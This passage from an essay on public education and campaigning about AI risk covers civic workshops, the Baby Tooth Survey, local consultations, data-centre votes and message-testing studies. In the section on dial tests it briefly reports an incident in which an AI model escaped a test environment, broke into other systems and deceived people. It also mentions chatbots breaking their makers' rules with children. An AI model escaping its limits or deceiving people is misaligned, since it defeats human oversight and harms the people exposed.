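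Dilhac described the result to the committee as ten principles, 60 more detailed ones and 35 policy recommendations, none of them binding. His group hoped to turn them into industry standards and to consult people across Canada. In 2020 it helped run online workshops on UNESCO's draft recommendation on AI ethics, which member states adopted the next year. Québec's 2021 privacy law requires organisations to tell people when a decision about them is fully automated. The declaration had asked for this, but European law already had similar rules and may have influenced the law more. Canada's federal AI bill died in January 2025 without a final vote.

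Canadian researchers still use the format. At the first "Gen(Z)AI" forum in 2025, young people heard expert briefings on chatbots and then worked on policy, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2025).

### St. Louis: measuring fallout in children's teeth

In the 1950s the American government tested nuclear weapons in the open air and reassured the public about the fallout. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) notes that scientists who questioned the tests risked being dismissed as Communist sympathisers. In April 1958 a group in St. Louis founded what became the Committee for Nuclear Information. St. Louis Beacon's *Baby teeth from the '50s still helping medicine* (2008) describes its members as scientists, doctors, dentists and concerned residents. They began to collect baby teeth that December.

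They were looking for strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout that the body treats like calcium. The Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey original booklet* explained to families that rain carried strontium-90 down to the soil, plants absorbed it, cows ate the plants, and people got about half of their intake from milk. Children's bodies then built it into their teeth. A baby tooth therefore keeps a record of exposure from the years when it formed, and it can be collected after it falls out naturally.

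Families sent in each tooth with a card about the child. Washington University's laboratory took the measurements, and the child got a badge. The Appendix's article gives a count of more than 250,000 teeth, while *Harvard University research revives use of decades-old famous St. Louis Baby Tooth* (Munz, 2021) gives about 320,000. Either count is very large for one metropolitan area.

According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the survey reported a thirtyfold increase in strontium-90 in the teeth since 1951, shortly before the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests above ground. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* gives a fiftyfold rise between children born in 1950 and children born in 1963, and links the survey's findings to the treaty. But children born in 1963 didn't start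 losing their baby teeth until about 1969, so President Kennedy can't have seen that figure.

### Did the teeth bring about the test ban?

Writers disagree about how much the survey mattered. The Appendix's article claims that it "ultimately persuaded" Kennedy to sign the treaty, and the St. Louis Beacon claims that the survey and a rise in childhood cancers together convinced him. Munz writes only that it helped speed approval, and Alvarez and Mangano (2022) write only that it "played a role" in ratification.

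The modest versions are more believable. The United States had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, when Eisenhower was president, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both sides a strong new reason to agree. PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*, a sympathetic account, accepts that Kennedy already wanted a treaty but argues that the uproar over children influenced him.

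There is some direct evidence that the survey helped the treaty. The committee's findings reached Kennedy and the Senate, and the son of two founding members remembers the president calling in the spring of 1962 to ask for his mother. In his July 1963 speech on the treaty, Kennedy spoke of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones". That shows he thought fallout in children's bodies would move the public, though other scientists and a large protest movement were making the same case. The survey probably made the treaty easier to defend, but there is no good way to tell whether the treaty would have failed without it.

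The scientific result is much firmer. PeaceVoice reports that average strontium-90 in baby teeth halved within four years of the ban, and *Strontium-90 in baby teeth as a basis for estimating U.S. cancer deaths* (Mangano, Gaus and colleagues, 2023) also describes a sharp decline. Harvard researchers are now using leftover teeth to study how exposure to metals in early childhood affects later health.

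The committee's approach to advocacy is also worth copying. It supplied information about fallout and left citizens to decide whether the tests were justified. This gave critics less to attack and let parents mail in a tooth without joining a campaign.

An AI coalition would struggle to find an equivalent of the baby teeth that families once donated for research on nuclear fallout, because loss of control over advanced AI leaves nothing in a household that a laboratory could measure. Present harms are easier to study this way. In 2021 the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a study in which about 37,000 volunteers had installed a tool for reporting YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube's algorithm had recommended 71% of the videos they reported. A university could ask union members to record what their employer's software measures, or ask families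 to donate chatbot conversations, provided that it protected their privacy much more carefully than a study of teeth requires.

### What each model costs and asks of people

| | Elements of AI | Montréal workshops | Baby Tooth Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Over 2 million sign-ups | Over 500 people | 250,000 to 320,000 teeth |
| What a participant does | Reads, answers questions, grades others | Debates a scenario and proposes a rule | Fills in a card and sends a tooth |
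| Time per participant | 30 to 60 hours | A short café session or a full day | A few minutes |
| Main running cost | Updating and marking | Experts and facilitators at every event | Laboratory work and record-keeping |
| What it produces | People who know some basics | Proposals and a public text | New evidence |

Once it exists, the online course takes by far the least work per person, since another thousand learners add little. Deliberation needs more staff as it grows. Montréal's project page lists 34 people who ran or supported the workshops, about one for every 15 participants, and doubling the number of participants would have required nearly 34 more. In return, participants could ask an expert a question and change a document, which online learners cannot do.

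The tooth survey required the least of each family, and most families learned only a little chemistry from it. But parents who had sent in a tooth had a personal reason to read about the results, and the results were news. An online course produces no new findings, so it depends on employers, governments and advertising to attract learners.

A convener could combine the three models at modest cost. People might take two hours of an online course before a deliberation, so that experts wouldn't need to give an opening talk. Afterwards, they could help collect evidence on whatever worried them most. For example, participants in Montréal's deliberations asked who could see a pupil's data, and parents could ask their own schools the same question.

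Students could do much of this work. They have already helped run the tables in Montréal and the course in Linköping. Many universities, including Harvard and MIT, also have student AI safety groups, but these mostly run reading groups for students who might go into research or policy. Some of their talks are open to outsiders, and universities also hold public lectures, as Harvard did in March 2026. No one seems to have counted how many outsiders attend the student groups' events. A group that has spent a term reading about loss of control could send two members to a nearby library that has a room but no trainer. The library would need to plan for turnover, though, because students who teach in the spring may have graduated by the autumn.

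## Faith groups, parents' groups and neighbourhood organisations

Churches, parents' associations and village clubs, like small libraries, often have a room but no trainer. Their members already meet every week or month, so a speaker on AI doesn't need to recruit an audience. Getting invited is harder, because most of these groups exist for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Starting from what members already worry about

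Outsiders usually get these groups to listen by starting with a concern the group already has. Nichol (2025), in *AI @ A Crossroads*, interviewed Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, spokesperson for the Coalition for Responsible AI, a Canadian campaign. He takes the possibility of human extinction seriously, but he began with jobs, schooling and daily life, moved on to scams and deepfakes, and discussed extinction only when Nichol asked about long-term threats. Starting with familiar concerns is fair as long as the talk covers the subject people came for. A parent who comes to hear about chatbots and gets a talk on superintelligence instead will feel tricked, and so will the person who booked the speaker.

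It matters a good deal who books the speaker, because a pastor or the chair of a parents' association is close to what Lazarsfeld called an opinion leader, someone members know and see regularly.

Religious groups usually approach AI through human dignity. In January 2025 the Vatican published *Antiqua et nova*, a long note on artificial and human intelligence that covers work, deepfakes and children who come to treat chatbots as people. It also warns that autonomous weapons could threaten humanity's survival, so a priest who wants to raise catastrophic risk has a Catholic text to start from. Pope Leo XIV, elected that May, told his cardinals that AI was one reason he had named himself after Leo XIII, who wrote about workers during the industrial revolution. The Church has about 1.4 billion members, but the note will reach a parish only if somebody there turns it into a talk. The Pro-Human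 AI Declaration, which has religious signatories, will likewise reach congregations only if somebody in them presents it.

Parents' groups often come to AI risk through their children's phones. In September 2025 two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, published a test in which adults used children's accounts on the chatbot service Character.AI for 50 hours. The testers recorded 669 harmful exchanges, about one every five minutes. They were looking for harm, so the rate is a poor guide to what an ordinary child would encounter. But like the families in St. Louis who collected teeth, the groups had produced their own evidence, which any parent could understand.

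A speaker could also use the test to explain how hard it is to make AI systems do what their makers intend. Character.AI's own rules forbade much of what the testers recorded, but the company hadn't managed to make its chatbots follow them.

### An hour with the Women's Institute

The Women's Institute is a British network of local women's clubs. On 1 September 2026, its branch in the Gloucestershire village of Randwick hosted Tim Davies as its monthly speaker. Davies works with Connected by Data, one of the groups that coordinated the Bletchley letter. *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track* (Davies, 2026) gives an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

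Thirty-one people, mostly women between 40 and 80, took part at six small tables. Davies used printed pictures instead of slides. He gave each table six or seven and asked people to choose one that matched how they felt about AI, which got them talking about their own experience. Then he asked when ChatGPT had reached the public. Most guessed 2015 or earlier, and the answer, November 2022, led to a discussion of how fast things had moved.

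In a demonstration for the Women's Institute, Davies asked an AI agent aloud for a short history of AI, which it wrote and sent to a receipt printer. The agent had tailored the history to its audience by comparing early programs to a cake recipe and machine learning to knitting. Davies used these comparisons to discuss what the system had assumed about the Women's Institute, which probably taught the audience more about bias than a definition would have.

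He then described five possible futures in about five minutes, from artificial general intelligence to a burst investment bubble. He didn't want to leave people frightened, so he tended to present the fears before the hopes. One participant told him afterwards that this had made AI sound too good. The next exercise was for each table to imagine gradual progress in areas such as work, education and politics. Some people felt it pushed them to accept AI when they might have preferred to refuse it.

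Davies ran out of time for the planned discussion of who should do what. He asked everyone to write a message to industry, government or their community, and 15 people handed in a card. He suspects that his main lesson, about the different kinds of AI and how they developed, didn't come across well without a visual aid. Several participants were visually impaired, and he hadn't considered how they would use the pictures.

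Most of these faults are easy to fix, and Davies himself recommends one and a half to three hours for such a session. The balance between fear and hope is harder to get right. An AI safety group would probably have given the first future much more than a minute, and a critic of AI hype might have left it out. If a speaker tells the audience how likely he thinks each future is and who disagrees with him, they can at least correct for his slant.

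### Canada's People's Consultation on AI

In October 2025 the Canadian government gave the public 30 days to comment on a national AI strategy, in what it called a "national sprint". Many rights groups, unions and researchers refused to take part. The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association's *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI Today* (2026) gives their reasons. They thought 30 days was too short for the people most affected by AI, that industry dominated the government's task force, and that the survey put economic benefits ahead of harms. They also objected to the use of AI to read the answers. More than 160 organisations and experts signed a protest letter, and the number later reached 275. Scassa points out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the government's summary of the results doesn't mention the controversy.

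Geist reports in *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026) that the government received 64,600 answers to its 26 questions and used four language models to find common themes. At a minute per answer, five officials could have read all of them in under six weeks. The models may have summarised the answers well, but people who distrust AI had little reason to accept an AI summary of their views.

The critics were also right to worry about who would respond. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), 35% of the respondents who described themselves worked in technology and another 25% in professional, scientific or technical services. The boycott probably made this imbalance worse.

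The groups launched their own consultation on 21 January 2026. Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada’s 30-day rapid sprint* (2026) describes three ways to take part: a basic submission, an advanced one for people with expertise, and a small local gathering. The website supplied background reading, a template and a guide for running a discussion. Carson (2026), in *People's Consultation on AI*, adds that the guide encouraged organisers to adapt the format to their group's size and setting. Carson mentions being about to run one of these workshops.

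The gatherings, or "micro-consultations", are the part most like public education, because people had to learn and argue about AI before they could write anything together. Telecommunities Canada, which represents community internet networks, used a simpler process. Its *Submission to People's Consultation on AI* (2026) summarises members' online answers and a Zoom discussion.

Submissions closed on 23 March, eight days later than planned. A week later, Cynthia Khoo of the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, sent them to the prime minister and two other ministers, with copies to several parliamentary committees. Marita (2026), who forwarded Khoo's letter to the advisers of one participating group, says that 12 of the submissions came from micro-consultations.

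| | Government consultation | People's Consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | 30 days | About two months |
| Responses | Over 11,000 people | 65 submissions |
| Format | Survey of 26 questions | Free-form, with guides for beginners, experts and groups |
| What happened to the answers | Four language models looked for themes | Organisers published them and sent them to ministers |

The total of 65 submissions comes from Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association asked for human rights assessments of public-sector AI and for openness about its use in immigration and policing. A Vancouver parents' group complained that public debate treats AI as inevitable. Several submissions raised the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account over violent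 activity but hadn't told the police.

Sixty-five submissions is a small number for a country of 40 million. Even if every submission had come from a signatory of the protest letter, about three quarters of the signatories would have sent nothing, though writing a submission takes far more effort than signing a letter. If each micro-consultation drew 20 people, about 240 Canadians discussed AI at them, and some may have learned a great deal. Loss of control doesn't appear in Future of Good's account of the submissions. At the launch, Fenwick McKelvey of Concordia University said that AI's "real existential threat is to democracy itself".

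The submissions had little visible effect. The Government of Canada published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in June 2026, and the minister's introduction credits the official consultation and the task force but doesn't mention the People's Consultation. The strategy promises new privacy and online safety laws and $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, but the government might well have promised these without the submissions.

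The strategy also promises free AI literacy training for all Canadians, partly through libraries and community organisations, "especially those in rural, remote, and northern regions". This could pay for the kind of local teaching that the consultation's organisers had to improvise. However, the strategy's main purpose is to increase adoption. It aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034, and it argues that people must trust AI before they will use it. A community group that takes the money should first ask whether its course may also teach people when to distrust AI.

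The government's next consultation, on AI transparency, ran from 23 July to 23 September. The industry department's notice, *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (ISED, 2026), lists serious incidents and the tracking of AI agents among its subjects. OpenMedia (2026), a digital rights group that had backed the People's Consultation, took part this time. The longer period met one of the critics' demands, whether or not the protest was the reason. But they were still left out of other decisions, and in October the campaign behind AI by All's *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society* was asking for permanent seats on the prime minister's new AI council.

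### Britain's call for teaching independent of the companies

British groups asked their government to pay for teaching about AI. In June 2025 the government announced a £187 million investment in digital skills and AI education, along with a plan for technology companies to help train 7.5 million workers. Davies drafted a letter in reply, *Critical AI literacy for all* (2025), which 70 people signed. It calls for lasting funding and for teaching that reaches parents, older people and marginalised communities through libraries and community groups. It also asks for materials that don't centre on particular companies or their tools.

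The signatories define "critical AI literacy" as technical skills plus an understanding of AI's social and environmental effects and of the forces that shape it. A course on writing prompts for one company's chatbot would not meet this definition. The letter doesn't mention catastrophic risk, though a teacher could include it under that definition.

Independence is harder to achieve than the letter suggests. One of the foreign examples it praises is Elements of AI, a Finnish course that a technology company helped create and still helps run. The course is useful anyway, so who controls the content probably matters more than whether a company is involved. Companies also know their products and can pay to keep lessons up to date. But a company that writes the lesson has an obvious reason to leave out the option of not using its product.

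The signatories were also an odd group to speak for people from "every walk of life". About half gave a university as their affiliation. One worked for a diocesan education board, and a few had sat on citizens' panels about AI. The government did not change its policy, and in January 2026 it raised the target for its joint programme with the companies to 10 million workers. Davies has since begun developing discussion materials himself, and he first tried them at the evening in Randwick.

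### Do data-centre fights teach people about AI risk?

A proposed data centre gives neighbours a practical reason to study the AI industry, because they have a public hearing to prepare for. More than 800 groups in 49 American states oppose some 1,500 planned data centres, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Many construction unions support data centres because their members build them.

Opposition to local data centres extends far beyond these groups. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, a March 2026 survey, 71% of adults opposed having one built in their area, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. But Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports that in November 2025 about 40% supported a local data centre and 32% opposed it. Opposition may have grown over the winter, but it's unclear by how much because the two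 pollsters asked different questions.

On 3 November 2026, towns and counties in 10 states voted on 41 measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Ohio held 21 of the votes. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that four Ohio towns banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts, roughly the demand of 20,000 American homes, while five others banned all data centres. Some measures in other states were only advisory. Most of the places that voted had already organised, so the results overstate how well such restrictions would do in a national vote.

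Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of building as voters' reasons, and Trapnell adds water, noise and land use. Ballots don't record reasons, so the best evidence is an open-ended question that Gallup put to a national panel in April. Half of the opponents named the use of resources such as water and power. Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes* reports that 14% mentioned dislike or distrust of AI and 12% mentioned its effect on jobs. Some people may have given both answers, so between 14% and 26% of opponents cited AI itself.

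A survey of 6,872 registered voters by the consultancy Milltown Partners found broader grievances, with 67% citing energy bills and 59% complaining that companies would keep most of the gains from AI (Fortune, 2026). Only 8% lived near a data centre. Most opponents therefore haven't experienced the noise or traffic, and many may object to data centres because they already resent the industry behind them.

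For *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) collected 798 posts about data centres from the discussion site Reddit, with more than 100,000 comments, to study what people argue about when nobody is polling them. They used a language model to sort the posts by whether they were for or against data centres. The opposing arguments fell into four groups.

| Subject of the opposing arguments | Share |
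|---|---|
| Use of water, power and other resources | 42.8% |
| Disputed choice of sites, and secrecy | 34.2% |
| Political opposition to data centres | 13% |
| Accountability of politicians and companies | 8% |

None of the four is about loss of control or other dangers of AI in general. Reddit's users aren't typical of the public, and a search for "data center" would miss anyone who had moved on to discussing AI itself. That gap is serious because those people would be the evidence that a local grievance leads to wider learning.

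Krystal Two Bulls, a Native American organiser quoted by Truthout, links data centres to surveillance and to the military use of AI. Other organisers focus on public money. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, at a projected cost of about $3.3 billion. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, quotes an El Paso organiser, Matthew Rodriguez, who said rural counties understood that the people closing their schools were "also giving billions to data centers". Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, credits years of work by Black environmental organisers, who teach about pollution and utility costs. This is real civic education, but little of it concerns what the computers in data centres might do.

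Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders worry that the focus on buildings hides the larger problem, the wealth and political influence of AI companies. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) also suggests that for some people, opposing a data centre may feel like the only concrete way to object to AI. Those people would have been worried about AI before the local fight, and the fight would have taught them nothing new about it. A single poll can't distinguish them from people who became worried during the dispute. Researchers would need to question the same residents before and after a dispute, and none of these studies did.

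A campaigner who tries to widen the discussion could also lose the audience. In a trial with 3,467 people, described by its organisers in Waging Nonviolence (2026), AI's environmental effects were the best predictor of willingness to act, and extinction came last. Secrecy is probably a better way than water to connect a local dispute to AI risk. Residents who had to fight to learn which company is behind a project, and what it has promised the council, already know why outsiders might want to inspect an AI laboratory. A speaker could start with that experience and let the audience decide whether the comparison holds.

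### Who is missing

Nearly everyone in these examples belonged to a group, or was confident enough to answer an official survey. People who have no union, congregation or club are the hardest to reach, and a coalition of organisations will tend to miss them. One remedy is to choose participants by lot, as citizens' assemblies do. Davies estimates that such an assembly takes 30 to 40 hours for 30 to 100 people, which is far too much for most neighbourhoods. A less demanding way is to go where people already wait, such as a clinic or a food bank, though organisers can't cover much in ten minutes.

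Rural people have taken a larger part in the politics of AI than in courses about it, most of which are held elsewhere. Gallup found no meaningful difference between urban and rural opposition to data centres, and small towns held many of the November votes. In Randwick, a village hall worked as a venue, but somebody had to travel there with the cards and the printer.

The global South is almost entirely missing from these programmes, which, apart from the Vatican's text, come from Canada, Britain and the United States. *AI and Civil Society*, published by CIVICUS, a worldwide alliance of civil-society organisations, calls for more Southern voices in coalitions on AI and for toolkits in as many languages as possible. Most of its recommendations concern how organisations use AI and protect themselves, rather than how they teach the public. It gives one encouraging example from Brazil, where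 campaigners won support for an AI bill with stronger human rights protections than the version that industry preferred.

The materials will need local examples as well as translation. Davies's examples included Britain's telephone health service and a local hospital. In Nairobi, where workers have labelled data and screened disturbing content for AI companies, a trainer might do better to begin with those jobs. Davies ran his trial for Citizens' Track on AI, a project to make community assemblies part of international AI governance. His British campaign group is the project's interim secretariat and may hand over to a new host. Groups in Kenya or Brazil would have more influence over the materials if they joined while the first ones were still in draft.

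## Which messages and speakers win attention and agreement

Whoever writes the materials for these sessions has to decide what to tell the audience first. They can begin with harms people already know about, such as lost jobs, scams and chatbots that befriend children, and bring in extinction later or not at all. Or they can say early and plainly that AI could kill everyone. Campaigners argued about this choice for years from experience and instinct. Researchers have been testing it since 2025, though mostly to learn how to mobilise people.

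### The case for familiar harms

Trippenbach and colleagues make the fullest case for starting with what people already know. They give three psychological reasons not to open with extinction. Reminders of death make people defensive, according to terror management theory, and defensive people dismiss the message and cling to their existing beliefs. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate sounds unrealistic. Finally, people engage more easily with information that relates to their own lives, and no one has experienced an AI takeover.

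Any parent can imagine the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot, and people tend to think events are common when examples come to mind easily. Trippenbach and colleagues treat this tendency as an opportunity for campaigners. It is partly a problem for teachers, because parents may leave a class overestimating a rare danger.

Search data fit the argument fairly well. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it. The Bletchley summit that November had little effect on those searches, and in August 2025 news of a suicide set off a much larger surge in searches for "AI suicide". Searches are a rough measure, though, since someone could follow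 a summit on the news without searching for it.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that outrage over chatbots' harm to children will produce laws on safety testing, outside audits and legal liability, and that regulators will later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. Their model is environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy. They admit that a government might instead set an age limit for chatbots and do nothing more.

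*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder, compares a protest by PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on extinction risk, with a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. PauseAI's biggest protest, held in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. In the same period, the petition collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI because marching takes far more time than signing a petition. But the petitioners had a planning decision they could win, which was a more immediate goal than any the marchers had.

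### The case for saying it outright

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants governments to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Its president, Nate Soares, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the first book on the reading list that Seattle's library published for its workshops. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives four reasons for talking about extinction directly.

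The first concerns honesty. He thinks people who fear extinction but talk about data centres' water use will argue badly because they don't believe water is the main issue. Listeners will notice something "off" and conclude that the speaker is either confused or hiding something. He also thinks it is unnecessary to raise other issues instead. He describes dinners where people worried about AI brought up terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was far more afraid of self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity and might exist within three years.

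The other two reasons depend on his view of the danger. Rules against deepfakes won't stop a company from building superintelligence, so a campaign that wins such rules may leave the main problem untouched. And there may not be time to spend many years moving people from familiar issues to unfamiliar ones.

A coalition should take the argument from honesty most seriously. A convener who privately fears extinction but publicly talks about electricity bills will look foolish when a member finds out. The argument from experience is weaker, because politicians who accept a dinner invitation from people worried about AI aren't typical even of politicians. It still has some support. The technology founder's essay opposes leading with extinction in public, but it credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with persuading over a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly back AI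 safety measures by talking about extinction.

In MIRI's communications strategy (MIRI, 2024), its communications manager wrote that many organisations already take a diplomatic approach, and that their staff often agree with MIRI in private but water the message down in public. She thought MIRI could fill a gap by speaking candidly. The institute accepted that people might discount its views or stop inviting it in the short term. That risk is reasonable for an organisation that mainly addresses policymakers and has a book to promote to them. It is harder to accept for a convener that depends on local hosts, such as churches, for meeting space.

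Soares also argues, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, that audiences treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker sounds ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious and serious threat. This is plausible and would be easy to test by having one person give the same talk both ways, but no one seems to have done so.

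Polls suggest that many people will at least agree with the direct message. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, although only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did a year later, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). But those respondents judged the statement by itself, and people give extinction much less weight when they compare it with other worries.

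### Eighteen messages against each other

Trippenbach and colleagues ran that competition in October 2025, using a survey method called MaxDiff ("maximum difference scaling"). They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and recruited 1,063 Americans online over two days. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. A typical respondent saw each message three or four times.

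The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times they saw it. Suppose a message about jobs appears 100 times, and people pick it as best 40 times and as worst 10 times. It scores (40 − 10) / 100, or 0.30. If a message about extinction also appears 100 times, and people pick it as best 15 times and as worst 35 times, it scores (15 − 35) / 100, or −0.20. If people picked at random, they would pick each message as best about as often as worst, and it would score about zero.

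| Theme | How it did overall | Who responded to it most |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | People of 65 and over with adult children |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages | The same group, and women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Mental health | Low, because of one unpopular message | People aged 35 to 44 |
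| Inequality | Low | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who still put it fourth |

Trippenbach and colleagues found that existential risk was the worst or second-worst of six themes for most groups, but fourth for the youngest adults. This difference matters to anyone planning sessions on a campus, but their summary omits it, saying that existential risk did worst "across all demographics".

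The unpopular message on mental health was a one-line story about an AI therapist who made somebody doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average rises to zero. One badly worded sentence could therefore pull down the average for a whole theme, and extinction also had only three sentences. However, the researchers found that theme made more difference than wording style, which suggests that better writing alone wouldn't have moved extinction to the top.

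The accompanying focus groups complicate the result for jobs. Participants cared a great deal about work but rarely connected it with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. A union steward is well placed to make the connection to politics, probably more so than a stranger with a leaflet.

MaxDiff scores are relative. Each question produces one best and one worst message, so the 18 scores average about zero, and someone who found every message convincing would still have to reject one 15 times. The scores therefore don't show whether the extinction messages, which came last, failed to persuade people or whether the jobs messages, which came first, succeeded. The study also had no control group and didn't offer anyone a petition to sign, so it can't show whether reading a message makes people more likely to sign one.

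They also had a position to defend. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, whose five-country survey pointed to the same two themes. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a policy think tank. They published their method and candidly listed its limits, and there is no sign that they rigged the test. But they chose the themes and wrote the sentences, and researchers who expected the opposite result might have written a more persuasive message about extinction.

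### What people choose and what they do

A more general reason to be careful with tests like this is that people aren't very good at predicting what will move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a trial by Ganga Shreedhar and two colleagues. People said that gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them, but when the team tried the messages on 350,000 Facebook users, urgent ones that told people what to do worked better, especially with pictures of floods. This could support either side of the argument about AI, since extinction is an urgent subject but the floods in the pictures were close to home.

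Changing what people think may not change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue with 14,779 people across two experiments. The chatbots raised the share who signed real petitions by as much as 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no correlation between how far the chatbots shifted attitudes and how far they shifted behaviour. Although human speakers might produce a different pattern, the study doesn't support choosing a message for its agreement scores and expecting it to win petition signatures.

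The British trial of 3,467 people comes closer to measuring behaviour. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran it in March 2026. While raising money for the trial, the lab's director planned to test eight versions of the message and record real actions as well as stated intentions (Nadel, 2025, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*). *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that, on the lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction, which came last, 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that overall figure doesn't show which message got the most signatures.

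Extinction ranked last in both tests, which makes that finding much harder to dismiss. Americans ranked jobs first, but jobs did only moderately well in Britain, where the environment came first. The American test had no environmental theme, so its respondents couldn't choose it. Neither test can show whether an untested message would do better.

People were also most worried about one risk and most willing to act on another. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern in Social Change Lab's research, and concludes that warfare is therefore the risk most likely to cause protests. That doesn't follow, because the environment topped the index of willingness to act.

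Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. Campaigns can use this finding, but it would be inappropriate for a library to design an event to make visitors angry, or for a teacher to try to anger students.

### From present problems to future ones

A speaker with an hour has time for both near and far risks, unlike someone writing a single sentence. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American research firm Engagious, describes an attempt to cover both. In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial up or down as they listen, showing researchers which passages win them over and which lose them. Engagious ran two rounds in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

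The script that worked began with present problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. It next described an emerging problem, a recent incident in which an AI model escaped a closed test environment, broke into other computer systems and deceived people. It then turned to catastrophe, first from people who misuse AI or use it to dominate others, and last from AI acting by itself. It closed with six policies, including government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a way to switch a system off in a crisis.

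The first version of the script, used in July, cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Listeners could reasonably wonder why executives who fear a product that much keep building it. For the August round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer struck them as scaremongering.

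This evidence is useful but limited. Engagious gives no group sizes or dial scores. If each round had four groups of about ten people, roughly 40 people heard each version. The firm also made several changes at once for the August script. It added the incident, acknowledged that the subject sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising, because users in July didn't believe AI had made them dumber. Any of these changes could have helped, and so could changes in the news about AI between the two rounds.

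Engagious's explanation is nevertheless believable, partly because it fits an argument from people on another side of the debate. Trippenbach and colleagues tried to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, moved the public when warnings about AI had not. They argued that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many could remember the Second World War, so nuclear destruction wasn't abstract. AI had nothing comparable in October 2025. The incident in the August script was far less serious than Hiroshima, but it was real, and it happened after the MaxDiff survey. It would be worth repeating the survey now, although existential risk might still finish last.

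A fair speaker would also tell the audience how much such an incident proves. It is evidence that a leading company couldn't keep one of its systems inside the limits it had set, but not that such a system could kill everyone or would try to. That claim needs a separate argument, and a horrified audience may not notice if the speaker skips it.

The order of the script partly answers Soares's objections to speakers who hide what they think and to approaches that take years to introduce the larger risk. The speaker says at the start that the talk will cover extinction, and gets there from jobs in forty minutes. Soares would have a stronger objection to the ending. Participants in the first round supported all six policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, and a campaigner might conclude that discussing catastrophe is unnecessary. But none of the six would forbid a company to build superintelligence,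 so campaigners who think that is the real danger would have won support for the wrong policies.

Specific policies won more support than general ones. Conservatives grudgingly accepted specific measures but disliked "more regulation" because they distrust bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. Conservative men also brought up China, and most of those who did wanted a binding international agreement. They were more open to a treaty than Bannon was at the Washington assembly.

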